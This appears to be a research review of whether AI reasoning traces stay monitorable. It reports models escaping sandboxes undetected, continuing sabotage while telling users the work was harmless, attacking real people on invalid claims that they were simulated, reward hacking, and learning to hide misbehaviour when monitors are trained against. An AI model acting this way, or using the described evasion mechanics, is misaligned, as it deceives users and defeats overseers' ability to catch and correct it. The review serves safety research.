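In May 2026, AISI's *Loss of Oversight* described how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode without intervention. Taylor and colleagues followed up on this prediction in their December report. The main figures appear in a Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

In December, AISI estimated Astra's no-CoT horizon in mathematics at about 40 minutes, compared with about 30 in the system card. No model AISI had tested before exceeded about 6 minutes, so the difference between the two estimates has little effect on the conclusion. Contamination would matter more, since it could inflate both.

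Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only by explicitly instructing models to do it, and gave no figures for how often they do so in ordinary use.

In another test, AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the runs in which it did not refuse, while earlier models had succeeded in less than 15%. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, which still refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs.

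AISI identified the newest model in the test only by the codename DERWENT and did not name its developer. DERWENT's success rate was 32%, lower than Mythos 5.2's but well above the earlier models'. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, but the success rates mean that OpenAI's finding that Astra's actions had become easier to monitor does not extend to every frontier model, or to tasks where a model is trying to avoid detection.

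### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are two configurations of one model, with Fable having extra safeguards for general use. Evidence on earlier Mythos models points to some problems that measures of controllability and no-CoT ability do not capture.

AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview, the first of the line, actively continued it in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7 never did. In cases where the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage, Mythos Preview's reasoning did not match what it presented to the user 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for the two 4.6 models. For example, it reasoned about sabotage but described its work as harmless.

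This kind of mismatch makes access to the CoT more valuable, because a monitor that reads the reasoning as well as the model's description of its work has a chance of catching sabotage that the description hides. But the 65% applies only to the small share of cases in which the model continued, so it does not measure how often Mythos Preview misleads users in general.

Mythos 5 posed a different problem, because its reasoning was readable but contained bad justifications. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, it attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches victims through software or services they rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and justified this with invalid arguments.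 It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

A monitor that accepted the model's claim that nobody was real might dismiss such an attack as part of a test. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, and they found similar behaviour in models from other developers. In such cases, the monitor has to check whether the model's claims are true as well as read the CoT.

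AISI found that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of a pre-release test, according to 凤凰网科技. Anthropic's own figures are lower because they cover only cases where its investigators judged that awareness of a test influenced the model's choice. They use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to judge this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such influence in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

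Awareness of testing does not itself make reasoning hard to monitor, and a model that writes down its suspicion gives the monitor useful information. But researchers measure monitorability in tests, so if a model writes or acts differently when it suspects it is being tested, its score may not describe how it behaves in use. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how far awareness of testing changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

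### Gemini 4 Argon

According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind also acknowledged a decline, with Gemini 4 Argon less monitorable than its earlier models. In one AISI test, Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its CoT. It might have reasoned differently if it had thought nobody was reading.

Two developers have reported declines in their own models, and AISI has found related changes in models from several companies. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own, and expects that monitors that see only actions or only reasoning may reliably catch less misbehaviour in future.

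## Does training on outcomes alone keep the reasoning readable?

Outcome-based reinforcement learning does not reliably keep reasoning readable. In experiments, it has made some models easier to monitor and others harder, depending on the tasks, the accuracy of the reward and the model's behavior before training.

### What the training rewards

Training starts with a task for which software can check the answer, such as a programming problem with a set of tests. The model attempts the task several times, each time writing a CoT and then an answer. A grader scores only the answers. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the better-scoring attempts more likely and the others less likely, then repeats this with new tasks.

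Let x be the task, z the reasoning, y the answer and R(y) the reward. The model has some probability π(z, y | x) of writing that reasoning and that answer when it gets the task. Training moves the weights in a direction called the policy gradient:

E[R(y) ∇ log π(z, y | x)]

Here ∇ log π(z, y | x) is the change in the weights that most quickly makes this particular text more likely, and E means the average over the model's attempts. The reward depends only on the answer, but the probability covers the reasoning as well:

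log π(z, y | x) = log π(z | x) + log π(y | x, z)

Each term on the right is a sum over tokens, and the same reward multiplies all of them. In practice, algorithms usually subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If two of eight attempts pass the tests and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. Every token in the two successful attempts then gets a weight of +0.75, and every token in the other six gets −0.25.

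Training on outcomes alone reinforces the key idea in a successful attempt as strongly as an irrelevant remark or a mistake that happened not to matter. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) points out that a model may keep earning rewards while systematically relying on incorrect intermediate steps.

If a coding agent writes that it will detect the test inputs, does so and passes, training on outcomes alone reinforces the admission along with the cheating. This helps monitoring. But an agent that reaches the same result in unreadable shorthand gets the same reward, so the training doesn't directly favor readable reasoning.

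Training on outcomes alone still favours some thoughts over others, because reasoning influences answers. Suppose a task is impossible to pass honestly. An agent that reasons "this would be cheating, so I'll leave the test failing" gets no reward, and training makes that thought less likely, while an agent that justifies a workaround as normal programming gets the full reward. A faulty reward could therefore encourage convenient justifications even though nobody grades the reasoning.

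### How the text can drift

If two ways of writing a step lead to the right answer equally often, training favours neither on average. But in any one batch, the attempts that use one of them may score better by chance, which makes that way of writing slightly more common. These accidents can add up over thousands of updates, much as a gene with no effect on survival can spread through a small population by chance. Some developers limit this drift by adding a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

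Training on outcomes alone can lead a model to reason in a private shorthand. OpenAI's o3, for example, wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether text like this helped o3 reach its answers, and about how much of it came from outcome-based training rather than later safety training.

A model can also switch between languages in the middle of a calculation, and a grader that checks only the final number does not penalize this. DeepSeek saw this in R1-Zero, an early reasoning model that it trained on outcomes. For the next model, R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. With that reward, DeepSeek was no longer training on outcomes alone.

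Garbled reasoning can come from the way a model is hosted, not only from its training. R1 produced a lot of gibberish when researchers ran it through one hosting company, but almost none when they used another. It also answered more questions correctly through the second company, which suggests that the first had set the model up badly.

Compression is a more systematic kind of drift. Reasoning tokens cost money and time, so a developer may subtract a small amount from the reward for each one:

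R(y) − λ × (number of reasoning tokens)

If λ is 0.0001, a model that cuts its reasoning from 5,000 tokens to 3,000 gains 0.2 in reward, provided the answer stays right. Any word that does not affect the answer now lowers the reward. Such words include connecting phrases and explanations that would help a human reader. They may also include a remark about cheating, once the model has learned to cheat well enough that it no longer needs to write about it.

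A length limit can have a similar effect without an explicit penalty, because an attempt that reaches the limit before giving an answer gets no reward. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) used compression as one of three ways to produce test models with less monitorable reasoning.

However, shorter reasoning is sometimes easier to monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained a small model on mathematics with three length limits. Its average monitorability score was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 0.29 with a limit of 8,192, although the longer limit gave slightly better performance. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the extra room encouraged rambling and repetition. Within a single model, longer CoTs are usually easier to monitor, but a model that learned to reason at length may be harder to monitor than one that learned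 to be concise.

### When the reward is accurate

The main experiments in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* provide some of the best evidence that outcome-based training can help keep reasoning readable. The researchers started with two small open models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights), that had already been trained on examples of long reasoning. They trained separate copies for 800 steps on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following, and some mixtures of these, rewarding only the correctness and format of the answers.

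The researchers then ran intervention evaluations, inserting hints into test questions. The monitor's g-mean², averaged over the two models, rose by 0.06 to 0.17 in the first 300 steps, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, it changed by anywhere from −0.04 to +0.09. The early gains are somewhat overstated because they compare the starting model with the best checkpoint (saved version) in that period, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

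Guan and colleagues had found a similar pattern in their study of OpenAI's evaluations. Xiong and colleagues report that monitorability in that study often improved early in training, then levelled off or declined.

Instruction-following data, such as tasks that require a certain number of paragraphs or particular words, helped most in the early phase. When the researchers trained the larger model on everything else and then added 600 steps of instruction following, its peak monitorability score was 0.64, compared with 0.54 without those steps. Training the same model on science lowered its score slightly on science questions and considerably on programming and sandbagging tests. Getting better at the tasks did not reliably make a model more monitorable.

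It is less clear that the models came to rely more on their reasoning. As scores rose, both the reasoning and the answer tended to depend more on the prompt, while the answer often depended less on the reasoning. The hints were in the prompt, so a model could score higher by paying more attention to it. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could give a false sense of monitorability. To check, they changed the conclusion at the end of a CoT and tested whether the answer changed with it. This measure mostly agreed with the hint scores in the larger model, but less consistently in the smaller one.

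The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. The smaller model scored 0.39 on average after training on easy mathematics problems, but only 0.21 after training on hard ones. The researchers attribute the lower score to the model rarely solving the hard problems, which gave it too few rewards to settle into consistent reasoning. Frontier developers need hard problems to improve their models, but problems that are hard for a small model may be easy for theirs.

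Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found more cause for concern. They trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle and used two measures that need no hints.

The first measure, causal importance, is how much the reasoning affects the answer. The researchers cut a CoT off after each token, made the model answer immediately and compared the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full CoT. If the model was just as likely to give that answer before writing anything, causal importance is zero.

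The other measure, sufficiency, is whether a reader can get the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model to solve the puzzle, once with the original question and once without it. If the model gave the same answer both times, the reasoning counted as sufficient. This test is stricter than many monitors need, since a monitor that sees the question could follow a CoT that refers back to it.

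In the main 3-billion-parameter model, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. In one task, the model had to apply a series of operations to a grid of numbers. It became more accurate, but its reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate grids. It had apparently learned a shortcut and no longer needed to write out the steps.

To test that explanation, Yu and colleagues trained other copies of the model to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where causal importance and sufficiency were both low after training, these copies did as well as the ones that reasoned, or slightly better. On the other tasks, the copies trained with reasoning did about 18 percentage points better. So training with reasoning had left the reasoning empty mainly on tasks the model could do without it.

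The model's initial reasoning habits also had a lasting effect. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which the reasoning had become nearly useless and first trained the model on worked solutions from o3-mini, without showing it the final answers. They then ran the same outcome-based training. With 512 worked solutions, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.75 instead of less than 0.1. Accuracy improved too. Outcome-based training can thus strengthen good reasoning habits a model already has, even on tasks where it fails to create them.

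### When the reward is wrong

Both of these studies used rewards that matched the prompts' instructions. In real training, some graders are faulty, and a model can earn rewards for doing something its instructions omit or even forbid. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) tested how such rewards affect the model's reasoning.

They used three open models, two from OpenAI and one from Nvidia, with between 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. For each of three tasks, they trained one copy with a correct reward and another with a wrong one:

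- In the length task, the prompt set a word limit. The wrong reward paid the model only if it exceeded the limit.
- In the judging task, the model divided a score between two responses that people had liked equally, one from a Gemini model and one from a Claude model. The correct reward favoured an even split, while the wrong one favoured giving Gemini 90%.
- In the programming task, the wrong reward paid for solutions that passed at least one test and failed at least one other.

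Both copies received the same prompts, so a monitor could not succeed just by detecting a mention of a suspicious hint in the reasoning, as it sometimes can in tests that insert hints. The monitor had access to the prompt, the intended goal and the CoT, but not the answer.

With the wrong reward, the models reward hacked in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for the copies trained correctly. The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. In the length task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long. In the programming task, results varied between training runs. In some runs, the two OpenAI models drafted their solution in the CoT, where the monitor could check it and often caught the problem. In others, their reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which left the monitor nothing to check.

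A stronger monitor helped a little on length and programming because it detected clues such as a long list of topics to cover or a draft solution. It did not help in the judging task, where the reasoning rarely discussed which company's model had written a response.

The prompt asked for a short answer, so the models reasoned about a short answer, while training separately strengthened the habit of writing a long one. This mismatch does not necessarily mean that they had learned to lie. Removing the word limit from the prompt left the models with nothing to contradict, but their average monitorability scores were slightly lower.

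Part of the influence passed through the reasoning without being stated in it. When Yan and Hewitt gave CoTs from the length task to the original, untrained models, the models wrote overlong answers about as often as they did after reading CoTs that openly mentioned the wrong reward. A plan that lists many topics leads to a long answer whether or not it mentions length as the aim.

These results differ sharply from the cases in which models wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw. One likely reason is that those models had to work out how to cheat on each particular task. Favouring Gemini or writing too much is a fixed habit that needs no planning, so a model can do it without mentioning it.

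Yan and Hewitt also developed a remedy that does not require developers to know what is wrong with the reward. They call it reward description training, and it has three stages:

1. The developer trains the model as usual and saves attempts from different points in training, with their rewards. Another language model compares high-scoring and low-scoring attempts and proposes eight descriptions of what the reward favours.
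2. The developer puts each description into the prompt of the original model and keeps the one that raises its reward the most.
3. Training starts again from the original model. Half of the attempts at each task include the description in the prompt, which leads the model to discuss it in its reasoning. The weight updates treat every attempt as a response to the ordinary prompt, so the model learns to mention the reward's real aim without being told it.

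The monitor's recall rose from 18% to 85%. One trained model wrote "We need to produce buggy solution", which is easy to flag. The average score for recognising which models had learned from the wrong reward rose from 0.17 to 0.59. A stricter score, which also penalised the monitor for flagging attempts that had not succeeded in hacking, rose from 0.13 to 0.37.

The remedy makes hacking visible but does little to prevent it. The average hack rate fell only from 87% to 79%, and most of that drop came from one model on the length task. The monitor also raised more false alarms about models trained with the correct reward, especially in the judging task, where an instruction to prefer a tie regardless of quality looked suspicious. The method also requires a second training run, which would be expensive for a frontier model.

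Yan and Hewitt's rewards were wrong on every example of a task. In a large training run, a flaw may affect only a small share of tasks and increase the reward only when the model finds it. The damage to monitorability could then be much smaller, but a language model would also find it harder to work out what the reward favours.

### More or less control over the reasoning

Studies of CoT controllability also conflict. In its March 2026 work on CoT-Control, OpenAI tested an open model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, at several points during reinforcement learning on mathematics and found that its controllability fell by more than a factor of ten. This is encouraging for monitoring, but training on mathematics does not reward following instructions about style, so the model may have become worse at following such instructions in general.

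OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning. It said it had put no direct pressure on Astra's CoT, so deliberate grading of the reasoning would not explain the increase.

A November study by Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers found that both reinforcement learning and training on text written by earlier models can increase controllability.

Model-generated data could have this effect in several ways. It may contain many examples of models carefully following detailed instructions, and a new model could learn to follow instructions just as carefully in its own reasoning. Developers also choose which generated text to keep. If they prefer neat, compliant reasoning, they put some pressure on the CoT even when they grade only answers in the later reinforcement learning.

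### What could reconcile the findings

The studies trained different models on different rewards, and they did not all measure the same property.

| Study | What the training used | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Accurate rewards in four subject areas | Whether a monitor could detect the influence of hints | Early gains of 0.06 to 0.17, then little change |
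| Yu and colleagues | Accurate rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle | How much the reasoning affected the answer | Fell on 19 tasks |
| Yan and Hewitt | Deliberately wrong rewards | Whether a monitor could detect reward hacking | Monitor caught 18% of hacks |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | Controllability | Fell more than tenfold |
| Pachocki | Reinforcement learning and model-generated data | Controllability | Can rise |

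Some of these results are compatible, because a model can become both more likely to mention a hint and better at controlling its reasoning. Training on instruction following could plausibly cause both, since it teaches a model to pay close attention to everything in the prompt, including hints and any rules about how to reason. If so, the data that gave Xiong and colleagues their best monitorability scores might also produce the kind of control that worries OpenAI. A developer who tracked only one of the two measures would miss this trade-off.

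The mix of tasks could also explain why controllability fell in the OLMo model and rose in Astra. Training only on mathematics does not reinforce a model's ability to follow arbitrary instructions, which a general-purpose assistant needs all the time.

Scale is another possible cause. In OpenAI's March tests of two families of open models, larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, although the effect weakened at the largest sizes. Scale may matter more because more capable models can do more tasks without written reasoning, and Yu and colleagues found that reasoning became empty on tasks where the model did not need it. The same training could then preserve useful reasoning in a small model but not in a large one. But Astra differs from the small models in its data and training tasks as well as its size. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train versions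 of one model that differ in only one respect and run the same tests on all of them.

Training data that describes monitoring could also affect how much control models have over their reasoning. Models now train on papers, news reports and online discussions about how developers read their reasoning. Bakker and Anwar made one of their test models less monitorable by training it on synthetic documents, so training text can affect a model's CoT without any reward. OpenAI also found in March that telling models about monitoring slightly increased their control over their reasoning. A model that has already learned about monitoring from its training data might show a similar increase without being told. This would explain why a new model starts with more control than an older one, but not why control rises during reinforcement learning, unless reinforcement learning teaches the model to use that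 information.

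## What happens when the reasoning itself is graded, on purpose or by accident?

When developers penalise what a model writes in its chain of thought, the model can learn to keep misbehaving without mentioning it. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore try to keep graders away from the reasoning during reinforcement learning. Both have nonetheless accidentally exposed it to graders while training models they later released. Even grading only the answers can change what a model writes in its reasoning.

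### Penalising suspicious thoughts

OpenAI published the founding experiment in March 2025. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues studied a frontier reasoning model on programming tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. The monitor, a weaker model called GPT-4o, was far better at detecting the cheating when it read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs.

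The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, so the agent lost reward when its reasoning looked like a plan to cheat. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) reports that training lightly against the monitor could improve task performance and suppress some of the unwanted behaviour, but training harder could lead a model to keep misbehaving without reasoning about it openly.

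An invented example shows how one penalty can have both effects. Suppose honest attempts at a hard task pass 20% of the time and cheating always passes. A pass earns a reward of 1, and the monitor subtracts 1 whenever the reasoning mentions cheating.

| What the agent does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cheats and says so | 1 | 0 |
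| Cheats without saying so | 1 | 1 |

If the agent almost always mentions its cheating, the penalty makes honest work the better option, and behaviour improves. But over thousands of attempts, the agent will sometimes cheat without mentioning it. Those attempts get the highest reward, so training makes them more common. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive.

A larger penalty doesn't help, because it leaves the last row of the table unchanged. The developer has to lower the average reward for silent cheating, either by repairing the tests or by catching the cheating in the agent's actions. If a second grader catches half of the silent cheating and cancels its reward, silent cheating still earns 0.5 on average. The grader would have to catch more than 80% before honest work earned a higher average reward.

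Training against a monitor can also affect more than the penalised words. Schulz reports Skaf and colleagues' finding that penalising specific strings taught models a more general ability to conceal their reasoning.

Developers still have reasons to grade the reasoning, such as improving performance and behaviour. Schulz mentions that they may also want to show users presentable text and could face legal pressure to leave no incriminating reasoning on record. Korbak and colleagues add that supervising the reasoning could help with tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. Developers can also reward reasoning for being more informative, as Bakker and Anwar did.

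OpenAI has nonetheless tried not to supervise its models' reasoning since o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that the company hid o1-preview's CoT from users mainly to avoid pressure to supervise it, and secondarily to stop competitors from training models on it.

Anthropic also avoids training directly against its monitors, but it does act on what they find, which can put indirect pressure on later models. To limit this pressure, it recreates a detected problem in a separate, simple test and tries out fixes there. The training data for the fix comes from a third source. The original monitor isn't used to develop the fix, so the company can still use it afterwards to check whether the problem is gone.

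### How grading the answer reaches the reasoning

Penalising a model's answers can have some of the same effects as penalising its reasoning. Schulz reports that in work by Marks and colleagues, a penalty for mentioning cheating in answers also suppressed discussion of cheating in the CoT, while the model continued to cheat. Marks and colleagues call this feedback spillover and describe two mechanisms.

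Parametric spillover happens because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. An update that makes a phrase less likely in answers can also make it less likely in the reasoning, especially if the model doesn't distinguish sharply between the two.

Conditional spillover happens because the model's reasoning influences the answer it writes afterwards. Suppose the answer mentions a shortcut 60% of the time when the reasoning discusses it, and 10% of the time when it does not. If the grader deducts 1 point when an answer mentions the shortcut, the average penalty is 0.6 points when the reasoning discusses it and 0.1 when it does not. Training then favours reasoning that leaves out the shortcut, although the grader never saw the reasoning.

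The policy gradient from the previous section shows where each mechanism comes from. If P(y) is the penalty on the answer, the gradient becomes:

E[(R(y) − P(y)) (∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, z))]

The penalty multiplies the first gradient, which covers the reasoning, and this produces conditional spillover. Parametric spillover comes from the second gradient, which covers only the answer but changes weights the model also uses to write its reasoning.

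Drori and colleagues (2025) demonstrated both mechanisms in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* and tested a remedy for each. To prevent conditional spillover, they applied the penalty only to the tokens of the answer:

E[R(y) ∇ log π(z | x) + (R(y) − P(y)) ∇ log π(y | x, z)]

One remedy rewards the reasoning when the task succeeds but does not penalize it for content the grader penalizes in the answer. Another, meant to prevent parametric spillover, uses one model to write the reasoning and a second to write the answer, so that training the answer model cannot change the reasoning model. These remedies gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

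Both remedies have practical drawbacks. Training two models takes more computing power than training one. Penalizing only the answer requires a penalty separate from the task reward, which a grader doesn't provide if it gives one overall score for correctness, helpfulness and tone. Developers routinely train assistants to give answers that look helpful and harmless, so some spillover into the chain of thought is likely even at a company that never grades it.

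### OpenAI's accidental grading

In 2026 OpenAI built an automated system to detect graders that could see the reasoning, and used it to scan past training runs. These graders were language models that read the record of an attempt and gave it a score that counted towards the reward. The scan found them in runs for several released models: GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.5 was unaffected.

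OpenAI showed Redwood Research an early draft of its findings and added information in response to Redwood's criticisms. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that, for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts.

OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability. Graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that could not about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. The models' scores on OpenAI's monitorability evaluations stayed fairly constant during the affected parts of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found its score unaffected, but did not rerun it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

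In further experiments, OpenAI deliberately put pressure on the reasoning and looked for changes in properties such as how confident it sounded. The amounts of training OpenAI tried were not enough to change these properties. All but one of the experiments had more affected samples than any released model.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. It estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. Its remaining concern was effects too small or too specific for the tests to detect.

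The comparison of graders, for instance, could not detect small effects. Two graders that cannot see the reasoning might disagree on 3% of attempts because their prompts differ, and the comparison would then miss a 1% change in scores caused by seeing the reasoning. Redwood Research guesses that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the affected grader scored 1.5% of them and the reasoning changed 1% of its scores, the changed scores would still cover 1.5 billion tokens. This is plausibly more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment has used to study how quickly training damages monitorability.

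The monitorability evaluations could also miss a change in something that models rarely write about. Redwood Research imagines a model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts and gets a lower score each time. That is 15 attempts per million across the training run (the review gives 150 because of a misplaced decimal point). The model might learn to stop mentioning these goals while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore its monitorability score, stayed the same.

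OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed this or some other worrying kind of admission. If it had, the CoT would probably still expose the model if it attempted something harmful. But OpenAI would have lost early evidence that the model had bad goals, and such a model might also find ways to cause harm that it did not need to write about.

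OpenAI's results therefore make a large, general loss of monitorability unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence about rare admissions. Accepting the results also requires trusting the company. Redwood Research found the evidence reasonable overall, but thought it would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

### Anthropic's repeated leaks

Anthropic has had several accidents of this kind. In April 2026 it reported that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a training task). The error affected episodes on graphical computer use, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. In some cases the reasoning reached preference models, which score text by how much people would like it, so the training may have directly rewarded reasoning for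 looking good.

The same error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier cases. A separate error exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to graders in less than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training. Graders could also see Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to prevent this.

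Anthropic published new estimates in its August 2026 risk report, which thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes:

| Model | Estimated share of episodes with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

These figures are lower bounds. Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously believed it had removed almost all the leaks, but then found more. The estimate for Mythos Preview is lower than the 8% from April, perhaps because the August figures count only exposed episodes that Anthropic later trained on.

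Anthropic now aims to keep the share of exposed episodes below 0.1%, according to a news item on Webull, a brokerage site. That would be a large improvement, but it would still allow up to 10,000 exposed episodes in a run of ten million. Redwood Research considers it plausible that even the exposure of less than 0.01% affected Opus 4.6's behaviour, because it came so late in training.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic suspects that its accidents did damage. In April, Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it might have made the model better at keeping secrets or reasoning opaquely. On the SHADE-Arena test of harmful side tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded undetected in about 3.8% of runs with long CoTs, compared with close to zero for earlier Claude models.

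According to thezvi, Anthropic believed by August that the exposure had substantially reduced Mythos Preview's monitorability. It cited the SHADE-Arena result but saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than earlier Claude models, which could explain some of the increase. To separate the two causes, Anthropic would have to train a comparable model without the exposure.

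More reassuringly, Mythos Preview did just as well on mathematics problems when Anthropic replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase. This suggests that the model was using the ordinary meaning of the words rather than a private code. But this test covers only what the model wrote down, while the main danger of grading is that a model learns to leave things out.

The two companies' findings differ, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that exposing 1.5% of attempts is harmless and exposing 5% is not, because the companies used different models, graders and tests.

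Redwood Research argues that Anthropic could have easily caught the larger error by reading 100 random examples of what its reward functions received. If 8% of episodes are exposed, the probability that none of the 100 examples is exposed is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would miss an exposure rate of 0.01% about 99% of the time.

Developers could check for smaller leaks automatically by changing only the reasoning in a finished attempt and recalculating the reward. If the reward changes by more than its normal random variation, the reasoning is reaching the grader. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty tasks before training would take a couple of person-weeks.

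### When reasoning and output mix

The rule against grading the reasoning is easiest to follow when a model finishes reasoning and then gives one answer. As Pachocki points out, current models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, so the line between supervised output and unsupervised reasoning becomes less clear.

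For example, a coding agent might write to another agent, "The tests are slow, so I'll report that they passed." If the developer treats the message as output and penalises it, the agent may learn to leave such plans out of everything it writes. If the developer treats it as reasoning and ignores it, the agent can keep sending dishonest messages. A long task may contain dozens of supervised messages, each of which depends on the reasoning before it and gives conditional spillover another chance.

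Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models write out considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He attributes this largely to Anthropic's training, but not mainly to the accidents. He thinks Claude models do not distinguish strongly between reasoning and output, and sometimes reason in the output, where graders can see it. Greenblatt has not tested this explanation, but it fits what is known about parametric spillover.

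He also expects that training against the reasoning mostly weakens a model's tendency to think in writing, without making it much better at solving hard problems silently. If so, monitoring would become less effective mainly on easy tasks, and less so on tasks that require long reasoning.

Models can also pick up these habits from their predecessors. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still older ones. Anthropic says some models at the start of this chain had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Filters that could read the reasoning had also selected some of the transcripts. OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones too, so fixing a faulty grader may not remove its effects from later models.

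Redwood Research thinks spillover and this kind of inheritance could plausibly matter more than OpenAI's small accident, and warns companies and activists against focusing too much on direct grading. Direct grading is also the easiest of these pressures to detect, because a developer can change the reasoning and see whether the reward changes. To measure the effect of spillover or inheritance, a developer would have to train comparable models with and without the graded answers or the old transcripts, which is far more expensive for a frontier model.

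## Do stronger models and new architectures need less written reasoning?

Stronger models can do more without writing out their reasoning, even with the same architecture. New architectures could reduce the need for written reasoning much further, because some let a model take many more steps before it produces any text. Both may have contributed to the drop in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, and researchers disagree about how much.

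### Doing more in a single pass

A transformer with 100 layers can take about 100 steps in a row in one forward pass. Better training doesn't raise that limit, but it can cut the number of steps a problem needs.

Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 200 one at a time takes 199 steps. A layer can do many additions at once, so a model could add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish after eight rounds. A model that has learned the formula n(n + 1)/2 only has to work out 200 × 201 / 2 = 20,100. A model's no-CoT time horizon can therefore grow a lot while its layer count stays fixed. Repeated squaring with a large divisor has no known shortcut, so the number of layers remains a hard limit on that task, however much the model knows.

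Better recall also helps with questions that chain several facts together, such as who was president of the United States when the author of *Frankenstein* was born. The model has to get from the book to Mary Shelley, from her to 1797, and from 1797 to John Adams. If it recalls each fact quickly and reliably, it can do this in one pass, while a weaker model may have to write down each step. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) reports that other researchers have found that Astra does well on such questions. Stronger models may also make fewer mistakes, and so write less text correcting them.

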